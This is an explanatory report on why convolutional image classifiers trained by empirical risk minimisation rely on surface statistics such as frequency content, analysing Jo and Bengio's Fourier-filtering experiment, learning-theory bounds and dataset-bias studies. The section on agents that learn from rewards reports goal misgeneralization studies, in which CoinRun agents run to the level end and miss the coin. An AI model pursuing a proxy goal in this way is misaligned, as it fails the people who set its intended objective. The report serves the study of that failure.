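# Empirical risk minimisation and the reliance of convolutional networks on surface statistics

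## Background: image classifiers, test sets and surface statistics

Engineers train most image classifiers by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the available model with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on a set of training examples. The model is very often a convolutional neural network, which takes in the pixels of a picture and returns the name of the object in it. During the 2010s these networks became the standard tool for object recognition and reached very high accuracy on pictures outside their training data. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, argued that this accuracy is a poor guide to what the networks have learned. In their account, training and test pictures share superficial regularities, so a network that learns these regularities will score well on both sets but will not stay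 as accurate on pictures that lack them.

### What a convolutional network computes

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes the numbers through a series of layers. The basic operation in a layer is to slide a filter, which is a small set of weights, across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products.

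The MIT lecture notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) apply the filter (−1, +1, −1) to a single row of pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The filter gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when centred on the lone 1 in the seventh position, and −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 when centred on the middle of the run of three 1s. The output reaches 1 nowhere else in the row, so a high output marks an isolated bright pixel. Filters for photographs are two-dimensional, often three pixels by three, and different filters give high outputs at edges, spots or changes of colour.

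Small sliding filters suit photographs because, as the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out, nearby pixels are typically related to each other. A fully connected network does not use this relationship. It takes the pixels as one long list, and shuffling that list in the same way for every image would give similar results.

Between layers of filters, the network usually sets negative outputs to zero and then pools the results, replacing each block of neighbouring outputs, say two by two, with one number, such as the largest of the four. Pooling makes the map of outputs coarser and less sensitive to shifts of a pixel or so. The next layer's filters slide over this coarser map, so each covers a larger part of the original image. After many layers, a single output can depend on most of the image. The last layer computes a score for each class, such as "horse" or "ship",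 by adding up the remaining outputs with a separate set of weights for that class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. This design does not determine whether a high score for "horse" comes from the animal's outline, the texture of its coat or the grass it stands on.

The network's weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them. *Readings*, a course page by Weinman, describes this as fitting a function to example data in repeated small steps toward improvement, a method called gradient descent. The procedure takes a batch of labelled images and computes the class scores. It then computes the loss, a number that is large when the correct class has received a low score. Calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. The procedure shifts each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands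 of times.

### How a test set measures the result

A network with millions of weights may reach a low loss on its training images by memorising them, so a low loss alone is little evidence that it can classify new images. Researchers therefore hold back a test set of labelled images that are not used in training, and report the share of them that the trained network classifies correctly. In this field, generalisation means accuracy on images outside the training set.

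Three datasets come up again and again in this literature:

- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of small colour photographs of the digits on house fronts.
- ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, whose best-known version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images.

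CIFAR-10 images all have the same small format. The test set consists of 1,000 randomly chosen images of each class, and the remaining 5,000 of each class form the training set. Because the split is random, both sets have the same mixture of cameras, backgrounds and ways of framing a subject. The test images are therefore in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data. Accuracy on them measures how well a network classifies more images of the same kind, but not how well it classifies out-of-distribution images, which come from a different distribution.

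Progress was fast by that measure. Krizhevsky's page lists a test error of 18% for an early convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and 11% when the training set also included altered copies of its images. By 2017 Jo and Bengio were working with networks that regularly reached an error of about 5%, and they noted that convolutional networks had sometimes outperformed people on some benchmarks.

### Images as sums of waves

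Jo and Bengio's argument concerns one family of regularities in particular, the frequency content of images. To see what this is, think of an image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with a certain spacing, direction and strength. The Fourier transform is the calculation that finds the waves; in the words of Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, it gives "a weighted sum of sinusoidal signals". Write $b(x,y)$ for the brightness of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$, both counted from zero, of an image $M$ pixels wide and $N$ pixels high. The formula, a sum over all the pixels, is

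$$B(u,v)=\sum_{x,\,y} b(x,y)\,\exp\!\left[-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{M}+\frac{vy}{N}\right)\right]$$

Here $i$ is the square root of −1, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of full cycles the wave makes along the two sides of the image. The magnitude of the complex number $B(u,v)$ is the wave's amplitude, or how strongly the wave is present, and its angle is the phase, which determines where the light stripes fall. The transform loses no information, because an inverse formula of nearly the same form rebuilds the image exactly.

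Jo and Bengio built their experiment on Fourier filtering, which deletes some of the waves that make up an image and rebuilds the image from the rest. For example, a very small image might have four identical rows of four pixels, each with the brightness values 9, 4, 3, 4. Each row is the sum of the average brightness, 5, a slow wave that makes one cycle across the image (+3, 0, −3, 0) and a fast wave that alternates from pixel to pixel (+1, −1, +1, −1). Because the rows are identical, no wave running from top to bottom is needed. Deleting the fast wave changes each row to 8, 5, 2, 5. The image still has a bright first column and a dark third one, and has lost only some of the finer variation.

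A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it makes across the image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a picture, and high frequencies carry the fine detail. The online chapter *Fourier transform* illustrates this with a photograph of a squirrel. The plain grey background is a low-frequency area because brightness changes slowly from one pixel to the next. The tail is a high-frequency area because hairs and background alternate rapidly. Removing the high frequencies blurs a photograph, while removing the low frequencies leaves something like a faint drawing of edges.

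### Regularities in natural images

In photographs of the natural world, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, whereas in an image of random pixels all frequencies would be about equally strong. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, took six photographs in England and Greece with no buildings or roads in them and computed their Fourier transforms. The pictures looked quite different from one another, but in all six the amplitude of the waves fell roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency. A wave's energy, also called its power, is the square of its amplitude, so the power fell roughly as 1/f². A wave with ten times the frequency of another therefore has, on average, about a hundredth of its power.

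Field explained the 1/f² law by viewing distance. When an observer steps back from a scene, every detail in it shrinks and moves to a higher frequency. For the statistics of scenes to stay the same at all distances, each octave (a doubling of frequency) must hold the same total energy. The number of waves in an octave grows with the square of the frequency, so the power of each wave must fall as 1/f². Field's sample of six photographs was small, and he conceded that it might be biased. He also named scenes that would break the law, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Jo and Bengio state the law more loosely, with power falling as 1/f^(2 − η), where η is a small number that varies with the type of image.

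A 32-pixel-square image has frequencies of up to 16 cycles along each side, which span four octaves: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16. With equal energy in each octave, about three quarters of the energy lies below 8 cycles, in about a quarter of the waves. An experimenter can therefore delete roughly the other three quarters of the waves and keep most of the image's energy.

Photographs depart from the general statistical law in ways that depend on their content, and these departures could help a classifier tell a ship from a horse. A street lined with buildings has many vertical and horizontal edges, so its waves are stronger in those two directions than the waves in a picture of a forest. Antonio Torralba and Aude Oliva studied such differences in *Statistics of natural image categories* (2003), which Jo and Bengio draw on. They used simple statistics of a whole image to predict whether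 particular objects were present, without first locating or outlining anything in the scene. Their result shows that the information is available to a classifier, but not that a trained convolutional network uses it. Jo and Bengio also cite a 2011 experiment in which Nicolas Pinto and colleagues placed computer-rendered objects in front of improbable backgrounds, such as a car hanging at an angle above a meadow. Pinto and colleagues suspected that vision algorithms depend heavily on the background when they categorise an object.

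In this report, a surface statistic is any measurable regularity of the images, such as their frequency content or local texture, that predicts the label but doesn't make the object what it is. The Morning Paper's *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to learn surface statistical regularities*, a summary of the 2017 paper for general readers, illustrates a background cue with the fact that cars tend to be on roads. A road helps to predict the label "car", even though a car would still be a car in a swimming pool.

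A network generalises narrowly if it is highly accurate on new images from the training distribution but loses that accuracy when the image statistics change, even though people still recognise the objects. For example, suppose a classifier relies on a surface cue and answers "ship" whenever the lower half of the picture is a smooth blue. If most ships in the dataset are at sea, and few other objects are, the rule works equally well on the training images and a random test set. It fails on a ship in dry dock, which any person would recognise. Failure on images too degraded for people to recognise would not be evidence of narrow generalisation.

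### The puzzle of 2017 and the four parts of the claim

Jo and Bengio started from a conflict between two findings. Convolutional networks were very accurate on test sets, but they misclassified adversarial examples, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described in 2013. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed so slightly that people see no difference, but the network now misclassifies it, usually with high confidence. Jo and Bengio took this sensitivity as a reason to doubt that the networks had learned abstract concepts at all. That left them to explain how the networks could classify new images so accurately without such concepts.

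They thought a model could generalise well either by capturing the high-level concepts in the data or by fitting superficial cues present in both the training and test sets. A network that relied on such cues would do well on any test set with the usual statistics, but an adversarial change could alter its answer by destroying the cues. Their main hypothesis was therefore that deep networks "exhibit a tendency to learn surface statistical regularities as opposed to higher level abstractions". They also urged caution in comparing networks with people, who grow up seeing an enormous variety of lighting, viewpoints and partly hidden objects, while a network has only its training set.

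The argument contains four claims, which need different kinds of evidence. One can be true while another is false. For example, a network might rely mainly on texture and still have learned a good deal about shape.

1. *Minimising training error permits reliance on surface statistics.* This is a claim about the training objective. The evidence for it is mathematical, and consists of definitions, proofs and small artificial datasets.
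2. *Trained networks do rely on surface statistics.* Here the evidence is experimental. Researchers alter one statistic of the images, keep the objects recognisable and measure how far accuracy falls. Jo and Bengio's own filtering experiment is of this type.
3. *Networks rely on surface statistics instead of learning more abstract features.* A fall in accuracy cannot establish this by itself, since a network may have learned a feature to which its final scores give little weight. Researchers also have to examine the features inside the network.
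4. *Networks fail when the statistics change.* The evidence is accuracy on images from other sources, such as newly collected photographs or drawings. The size of the loss matters here as well as its existence, and so does the date of the network, because a result for a model of 2017 need not hold for its successors.

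## What minimising training error does and does not require

Jo and Bengio's hypothesis can be true only if a network can meet its training objective by learning surface statistics. Statistical learning theory defines that objective precisely enough to check whether this is possible.

### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose that every image $x$ and its label $y$ are a random draw from a probability distribution $P$, which fixes how often each kind of picture turns up and which label goes with it. A model $f$ gives the image the label $f(x)$, and its loss on that image is $\ell(f(x),y)$. The simplest loss, and the one meant here unless the text names another, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution:

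$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With this loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. Nobody can compute it for photographs, because nobody knows $P$. What engineers have is a set of $n$ training examples, and from these they can compute the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

ERM, a principle that goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, chooses the model in a set $F$ with the lowest $\hat R$. This model is used in place of the one with the lowest risk, which is unknown. For a neural network, $F$ contains one model for every setting of the weights.

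Both formulas depend on a model only through its answers. A model that responds to the outlines of ships and one that responds to the blue of the sea have the same empirical risk if they give the same answers on the training images.

A low empirical risk is useful only if the risk is low too. For a single model chosen in advance, the law of large numbers brings the two together as $n$ grows. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out that this argument does not cover the model that ERM picks. The procedure selected that model for doing well on these very examples, so its empirical risk is a biased estimate. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved the problem by bounding the gap for all the models in $F$ at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive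 Ability*, give the classic bound for two-class problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$\big|R_P(f)-\hat R(f)\big|<\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+8\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $F$, which measures how flexible the set of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the models in $F$ can label in every possible way using two labels. With 50,000 examples, a VC dimension of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.13, so a model with a training error of 5% would have an error of at most 18% on new images.

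The theorem requires the training examples to be independent draws from $P$, and the risk on the left is the risk on that same $P$. The random split of CIFAR-10 comes close to meeting this condition, so a good score on its test set is unsurprising. The theorem gives no guarantee for pictures from any other source.

### Why the classic bound explains little about large networks

Even where its condition holds, the bound is useless for modern networks. Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, but with 50,000 examples the bound's right-hand side passes 1 once the VC dimension reaches about 1,100. For networks that set negative outputs to zero, Yu and colleagues put the VC dimension at the number of weights times the number of layers. By that formula, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about 25 million weights in 50 layers, would have a VC dimension of more than a billion.

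Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that better arithmetic would not fix this. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks reached zero training error, although the only thing to learn was which label each image had been given. On test images they did no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy. Networks of the same design, trained on the true labels, classify most test images correctly. A bound that depends only on the set of models and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it must allow for a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error. The good test scores must therefore be explained by the regularities of real labels or by which of the models that fit the data gradient descent finds.

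Theorists have since made progress on both. Bartlett and colleagues review cases, mainly linear models and networks that behave much like them, in which gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. They split such a fit into a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which absorbs the noise in the training labels and has little effect on other inputs. Yu and colleagues proved a newer kind of bound for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose that a network with $W_0$ hidden units can classify everything in $P$ correctly and by a clear margin. Then, with high probability, any network with $W$ hidden units that minimises the empirical risk has an error on $P$ of the order of

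$$\frac{W_0}{W}+\frac{W_0}{\sqrt n}$$

once the size of the input and of the margin are held fixed and a small term for bad luck in the sample is left out. The error bound shrinks as the network grows, which agrees with practice, whereas the classic bound gets worse. Theorists have yet to work out exact requirements of this kind for deep networks.

These results assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution $P$. They help explain why accuracy carries over from the training set to a random test set, and they would still hold if texture alone separated the classes in $P$. If a small network could compute the cue, $W_0$ would be smaller and the guarantee stronger.

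### A bound for a changed distribution

Shai Ben-David and colleagues dealt with a change of distribution in a 2010 theorem. Let $S$ be the distribution of the training images and $T$ that of the images the model meets later. For every $f$ in $F$,

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+D(S,T)+\lambda$$

$$D(S,T)=\max_{g,h\in F}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S[g\neq h]-\Pr\nolimits_T[g\neq h]\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in F}\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big]$$

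The divergence $D$ measures the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any pair of models disagrees. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let $h$ be the best joint model. On an image from $T$, $f$ can be wrong only if $h$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_T(f)\le R_T(h)+\Pr_T[f\neq h]$. By the definition of $D$, the models disagree on $T$ at most $D$ more often than on $S$. On an image from $S$, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_S[f\neq h]\le R_S(f)+R_S(h)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

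Minimising training error reduces only the first term, $R_S(f)$. For a given set of models, $D$ depends on the two distributions of images and $\lambda$ depends also on the labels in $T$, so neither changes when gradient descent adjusts the weights. An engineer with unlabelled images from $T$ could estimate $D$, but would need labelled ones to estimate $\lambda$. Ordinary training uses no images from $T$.

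### When the surface cue is the better predictor

A model can minimise training error, as ERM requires, and still fail on later data. For example, suppose half of all pictures show ships and half show horses, and a model can use two cues, shape and texture. Shape indicates the correct class in 90% of pictures, both in training and later. Texture indicates it in 95% of training pictures but only 50% of later ones, which is no better than chance. The cues are independent given the label, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

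When the shape cue points to "ship", the odds in favour of a ship are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. For texture in the training data they are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Independent cues multiply the odds, so their logarithms add. Write $s=+1$ when shape points to "ship" and $s=-1$ when it points to "horse", and define $t$ in the same way for texture. In training,

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{ship}\mid s,t)}{\Pr(\text{horse}\mid s,t)}=2.20\,s+2.94\,t$$

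because $\ln 9=2.20$ and $\ln 19=2.94$. The best possible rule answers "ship" when this sum is positive. If the cues agree, the answer is obvious. If they conflict, texture has the larger weight and decides.

The cues conflict in 14% of the training pictures. Texture is right and shape wrong in 9.5% of all pictures, and the reverse is true in 4.5%. A model that followed shape in these conflicts would be 5 percentage points less accurate, so ERM with enough data returns the model that follows texture, which scores 95% in training. Later the cues conflict in half of all pictures, and texture is right in only a tenth of those conflicts. The texture model's score then falls to 50%, whereas a model that used shape alone would have scored 90% both times.

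More training pictures would only make ERM more certain to return the texture rule, and a random test set would rank it above the shape rule, by 95% to 90%. Ben-David's bound does not separate the two rules correctly either:

| Rule | Training error | Divergence $D$ | Joint error $\lambda$ | Bound on later error | Actual later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow texture | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
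| Follow shape | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The divergence is 0.36 because the cues conflict in 14% of pictures before the change and in 50% after it. The joint error comes from the shape rule, which has an error of 0.10 on each distribution. The divergence and joint error are the same for both rules, so ranking the rules by the bound is the same as ranking them by training error, which favours the rule that does worse after the change.

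The optimal model gives shape a weight of 2.20, which raises the model's confidence when the cues agree and lowers it when they conflict, but never changes its answer. The answers alone would therefore not reveal that the model had learned anything about shape. The example assumes that texture predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is true of real photographs and of the features a real network can compute.

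### When both cues are perfect

Now let both cues be right in every training picture. Then $s$ and $t$ are always equal, and a model that gives them the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ computes

$$w_s s+w_t t=(w_s+w_t)\,s$$

Any model for which $w_s+w_t$ is positive classifies every training picture correctly. Its predictions when the cues conflict depend on the difference $w_s-w_t$, but the training pictures contain no conflicts. If texture later matches the label in only 50% of pictures while shape stays perfect, a model with the larger weight on shape stays at 100% accuracy and one with the larger weight on texture falls to 50%. ERM does not distinguish between these models, and neither do the smooth losses that engineers use in practice, since they too depend only on the sum. The starting weights and the path of gradient descent then determine which model training produces.

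D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from structural failures, in which high accuracy on the training distribution conflicts with the behaviour people want, as with the 95% texture cue. Their example is a convolutional network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn it around lesions they judged cancerous, so it was informative in the training photographs, but it would be missing if the network made the diagnosis instead.

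Repeating the training should distinguish the two kinds of failure. Every well-trained model should have the same defect if the data favour the surface cue, but models may differ from one run to the next if the data support either cue equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences among models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another. The researchers built 1,000 predictors that used different representatives of each cluster of such variants. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British. The predictors' ranks in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

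For images, the same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies reached a test accuracy of 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers concluded that even when test accuracy was held fixed, accuracy under a change of distribution remained substantially uncertain. Their method can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out, because if gradient descent tends towards the same cue in every run, all 50 copies will share a defect that the data did not make necessary.

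### Cues that belong to the collection

A surface cue raises a test score only if the test images contain it too. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve object-recognition datasets and trained a simple classifier, using hand-designed summaries of each image, to identify which dataset an image came from. The best version was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by guessing. They then used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, so that the choice of scene mattered less, and the classifier still identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% by guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

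These collection habits were accompanied by lower accuracy on other datasets. When Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures with cars in them, the average precision, a score for how well a classifier ranks such pictures above the rest, was 53.4% on the classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on the other five. The relative loss ranged from 7% for a classifier trained on PASCAL to 73% for one trained on Caltech-101. Some of that variation arose because Caltech-101 was a much easier test set than most of the others.

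The enormous web collections of later years still have such habits. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, which hold between 12 million and a billion images each. A modern convolutional network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

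To test whether memorisation could explain the 84.7% accuracy on real collections, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With 10,000 images per set and no data augmentation, the network learned the training labels perfectly but scored about 33% on held-out images, which is chance level. Zhang's random-label experiment had the same outcome. The accuracy on real collections must therefore come from patterns that a collection's training and held-out images share.

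Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. Liu and He found that accuracy stayed well above chance after they blurred the images, added noise or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, where it was 68.4%. They inferred that the network used more than low-level traces such as those of image compression. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained a separate classifier on each of several reduced versions of the images. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.2% with only the high frequencies, 70.4% with only the low ones and 73.2% with only the outlines of objects. A text classifier given only one-sentence captions reached 63.8%. Yet shuffling 16-by-16-pixel squares within each image barely lowered accuracy, so the network did not need the overall layout of a picture.

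Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of the effect to image size. The collections differ in original resolution, and resizing the images to a common format leaves traces of that difference. The researchers gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the classifiers assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers trained on photographs that they had first shrunk and then enlarged, which weakens the traces, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also sorted the photographs into three groups without using the dataset labels, based on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images, and the researchers concluded that the collections differ little in content.

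The artificial textures are good evidence that the classifiers use resolution, but the sorting experiment is weaker evidence about content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used the same method to separate ordinary images from artificially enlarged ones, it did no better than chance, although a simple classifier trained on the same features was right 77% of the time. The method could therefore miss differences in content too. Together with the result for captions, this evidence suggests that the collections differ in both content and resolution. The traces of resizing are more relevant to Jo and Bengio's argument, because they are clearly surface statistics and appear in both training and held-out images.

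Ben-David's bound is also looser when the collections are easy to tell apart. If $F$ contains a model that separates images of $S$ from images of $T$ with accuracy $a$, and another that always gives the same answer, then $D$ is at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 90% gives a $D$ of at least 0.8. For networks that recognise collections this well, the bound guarantees almost nothing about later accuracy, though it does not show that accuracy will fall.

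These studies do not by themselves establish the claim about object recognition, because a trace present in every image of a dataset cannot help a network tell a horse from a ship unless it varies with the class. Some datasets do contain cues that vary with the class. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a convolutional network classified photographs from a collection of faces far better than chance using only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the top left corner of each, so it did not need to recognise a face. The study also excluded the class "fruit" from another dataset because the white background of its pictures could have revealed the class.

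### Agents that learn from rewards

The same reasoning applies to agents that learn from rewards instead of labels. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward. In the experiment reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so fetching the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the experimenters later put the coin in random places, agents would miss it and carry on to the end of the level. This happened less often if the coin had also been in random places in some of the training levels, where running to the end did not guarantee the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe such failures within the framework of ERM, as two settings of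 the weights that do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for agents that remain competent, such as one that dodges every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. It is less clear how completely the CoinRun agents disregard the coin. The 2021 agents missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have. In a later version of the experiment, in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a difference that skill at avoiding monsters and lava might explain. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

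## Jo and Bengio's Fourier-filtering experiment

Jo and Bengio tested whether trained networks rely on surface statistics by altering images from SVHN and CIFAR-10 and measuring how much accuracy the networks lost.

Jo and Bengio set three conditions for a change to the images. People must recognise the objects almost exactly as well as before, the altered images must have clearly different statistics, and a network trained on one version must lose a non-trivial amount of accuracy on another. Because the last condition is an experimental outcome, researchers who keep only the changes that meet it can show that networks depend on some surface statistics, but not how typical the loss is.

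### The two filters

Both filters delete some of an image's waves. Let $M$ be a mask with a 1 for every entry of the Fourier transform to keep and a 0 for every entry to delete. The filtered version of an image $x$ is then

$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\cdot\mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ its inverse.

The radial mask keeps every wave whose frequency, $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, is at most a radius $r$, and blurs the image by removing the higher frequencies. Jo and Bengio chose a radius of 4.25 cycles for SVHN, which contains house numbers, and 11 for CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. The transform of a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 entries, of which the SVHN mask keeps 61 (6%) and the CIFAR-10 mask keeps 377 (37%). If the power of CIFAR-10 images falls as 1/f², those 377 entries hold about 85% of the energy, excluding the average brightness.

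The random mask deletes each entry with probability 0.1, whatever its frequency. Jo and Bengio drew the mask once and applied it to every image in training and testing, but it differed between the red, green and blue grids. It could therefore delete a strong, low-frequency wave from one colour and leave the same wave in the others, which would explain why some random masks visibly changed the pictures' colours.

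Jo and Bengio left out MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. Most of each MNIST image is empty, and the digits became very hard to recognise after filtering.

### The networks and their errors

The networks were Preact-ResNets, a kind of residual network. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes it possible to train networks with a great many layers. Jo and Bengio used versions with 92 and 200 layers. They trained each version separately on the unfiltered images, the radially filtered images, the randomly filtered images and all three sets together, and tested every trained network on all three versions of the test set. The deeper networks had these errors:

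| Dataset | Training images | Error on unfiltered | Error on radial | Error on random | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Radial | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 |
| SVHN | Unfiltered | 1.88% | 8.31% | 2.42% | 6.43 |
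| SVHN | Radial | 3.56% | 4.90% | 4.77% | 1.34 |
| SVHN | Random | 2.95% | 9.85% | 1.96% | 7.89 |
| SVHN | All three | 1.94% | 4.87% | 2.06% | 2.93 |

The test gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a network's highest and lowest accuracy on the three versions of the test set. The 28% gap in Jo and Bengio's abstract is for the CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly filtered images. Engineers do not normally train on such images, so the 18.15 points lost by the network with ordinary training are more relevant to practice. The gaps are smaller on SVHN, but the radial filter multiplied the error of the network with ordinary training by about the same factor on both datasets, 4.5 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on SVHN.

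The errors also depend on whether the change removes or restores fine detail. Both networks trained on radially filtered images did better on unfiltered images than on new filtered ones, despite having trained only on filtered images. The CIFAR-10 network's error was 7.07% on filtered images and 6.35% on unfiltered ones. These networks had not come to depend on the absence of high frequencies. Jo and Bengio's summary, that networks tend to "latch onto" the image statistics of the training set, fits the results much better when detail is removed than when it is restored.

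Depth made little difference. Going from 92 to 200 layers reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's gap from 20.21 to 18.15 points, and every other gap changed by less than one point. Jo and Bengio used a single random seed, so even the two-point improvement might be due to the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues' results for 50 copies of ResNet-50 are a reason for caution. The random mask was also drawn only once, and another draw might have deleted more or fewer of the strong waves.

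A partial replication suggests that the large loss under the radial filter was not due to chance. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) tested four other convolutional networks, all trained on ordinary images, on CIFAR-10 test images filtered with a radial mask of the same radius, 11.

| Network | Accuracy on unfiltered | Accuracy at radius 11 | Loss in points |
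|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 78.1% | 16.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 89.9% | 76.1% | 13.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.6% | 74.5% | 18.1 |
| DenseNet | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |

Jo and Bengio's loss of 18.15 points lies well inside this range. No one appears to have published a replication of their full grid of training and test sets or of their experiments with the random mask. No one appears to have published a test of either mask on networks from 2025 or 2026.

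### How much of the loss is missing information

A blurred picture contains less information than a sharp one, so even a classifier that made perfect use of the remaining information could lose some accuracy. The test gap includes this unavoidable loss. Jo and Bengio's grid makes it possible to separate that loss from the rest of the gap, because the network trained on radially filtered images shows how well a network of the same design can do with the information that is left.

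On radially filtered CIFAR-10 images, that network has an error of 7.07% and the ordinary network 23.37%. Missing information cannot explain the 16.30-point difference, because the first network classified that many more images correctly from the same pixels. It could explain at most 1.85 points of the ordinary network's 18.15-point loss in accuracy. The 16.30 points are a minimum, because a better classifier might have an error below 7.07% on the filtered images.

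For SVHN, by contrast, only about half of the increase in error is evidence of reliance on the deleted frequencies. The ordinary network's error rises from 1.88% to 8.31%, while the network trained on radially filtered house numbers has an error of 4.90%. Of the 6.43-point increase, 3.41 points are therefore avoidable and up to 3.02 may be due to missing information. With only 6% of the entries left, some digits may have become hard for any classifier to read.

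Doing this for every network, by subtracting the error of the network trained on the same version as the test images, gives the excess error in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training images | Excess on unfiltered | Excess on radial | Excess on random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unfiltered | 0 | 16.30 | 5.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Radial | 1.13 | 0 | 11.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.25 | 27.12 | 0 |
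| CIFAR-10 | All three | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| SVHN | Unfiltered | 0 | 3.41 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | Radial | 1.68 | 0 | 2.81 |
| SVHN | Random | 1.07 | 4.95 | 0 |
| SVHN | All three | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.10 |

This correction strengthens the evidence from CIFAR-10, where nearly all of the large gaps remain. It also shows that the test gap is a flawed measure. The SVHN network trained on all three versions does about as well on each version as a network trained on that version alone, yet its test gap is 2.93 points, more than twice that of the network trained only on radially filtered images. Almost all of this gap arises because the blurred digits are harder to classify.

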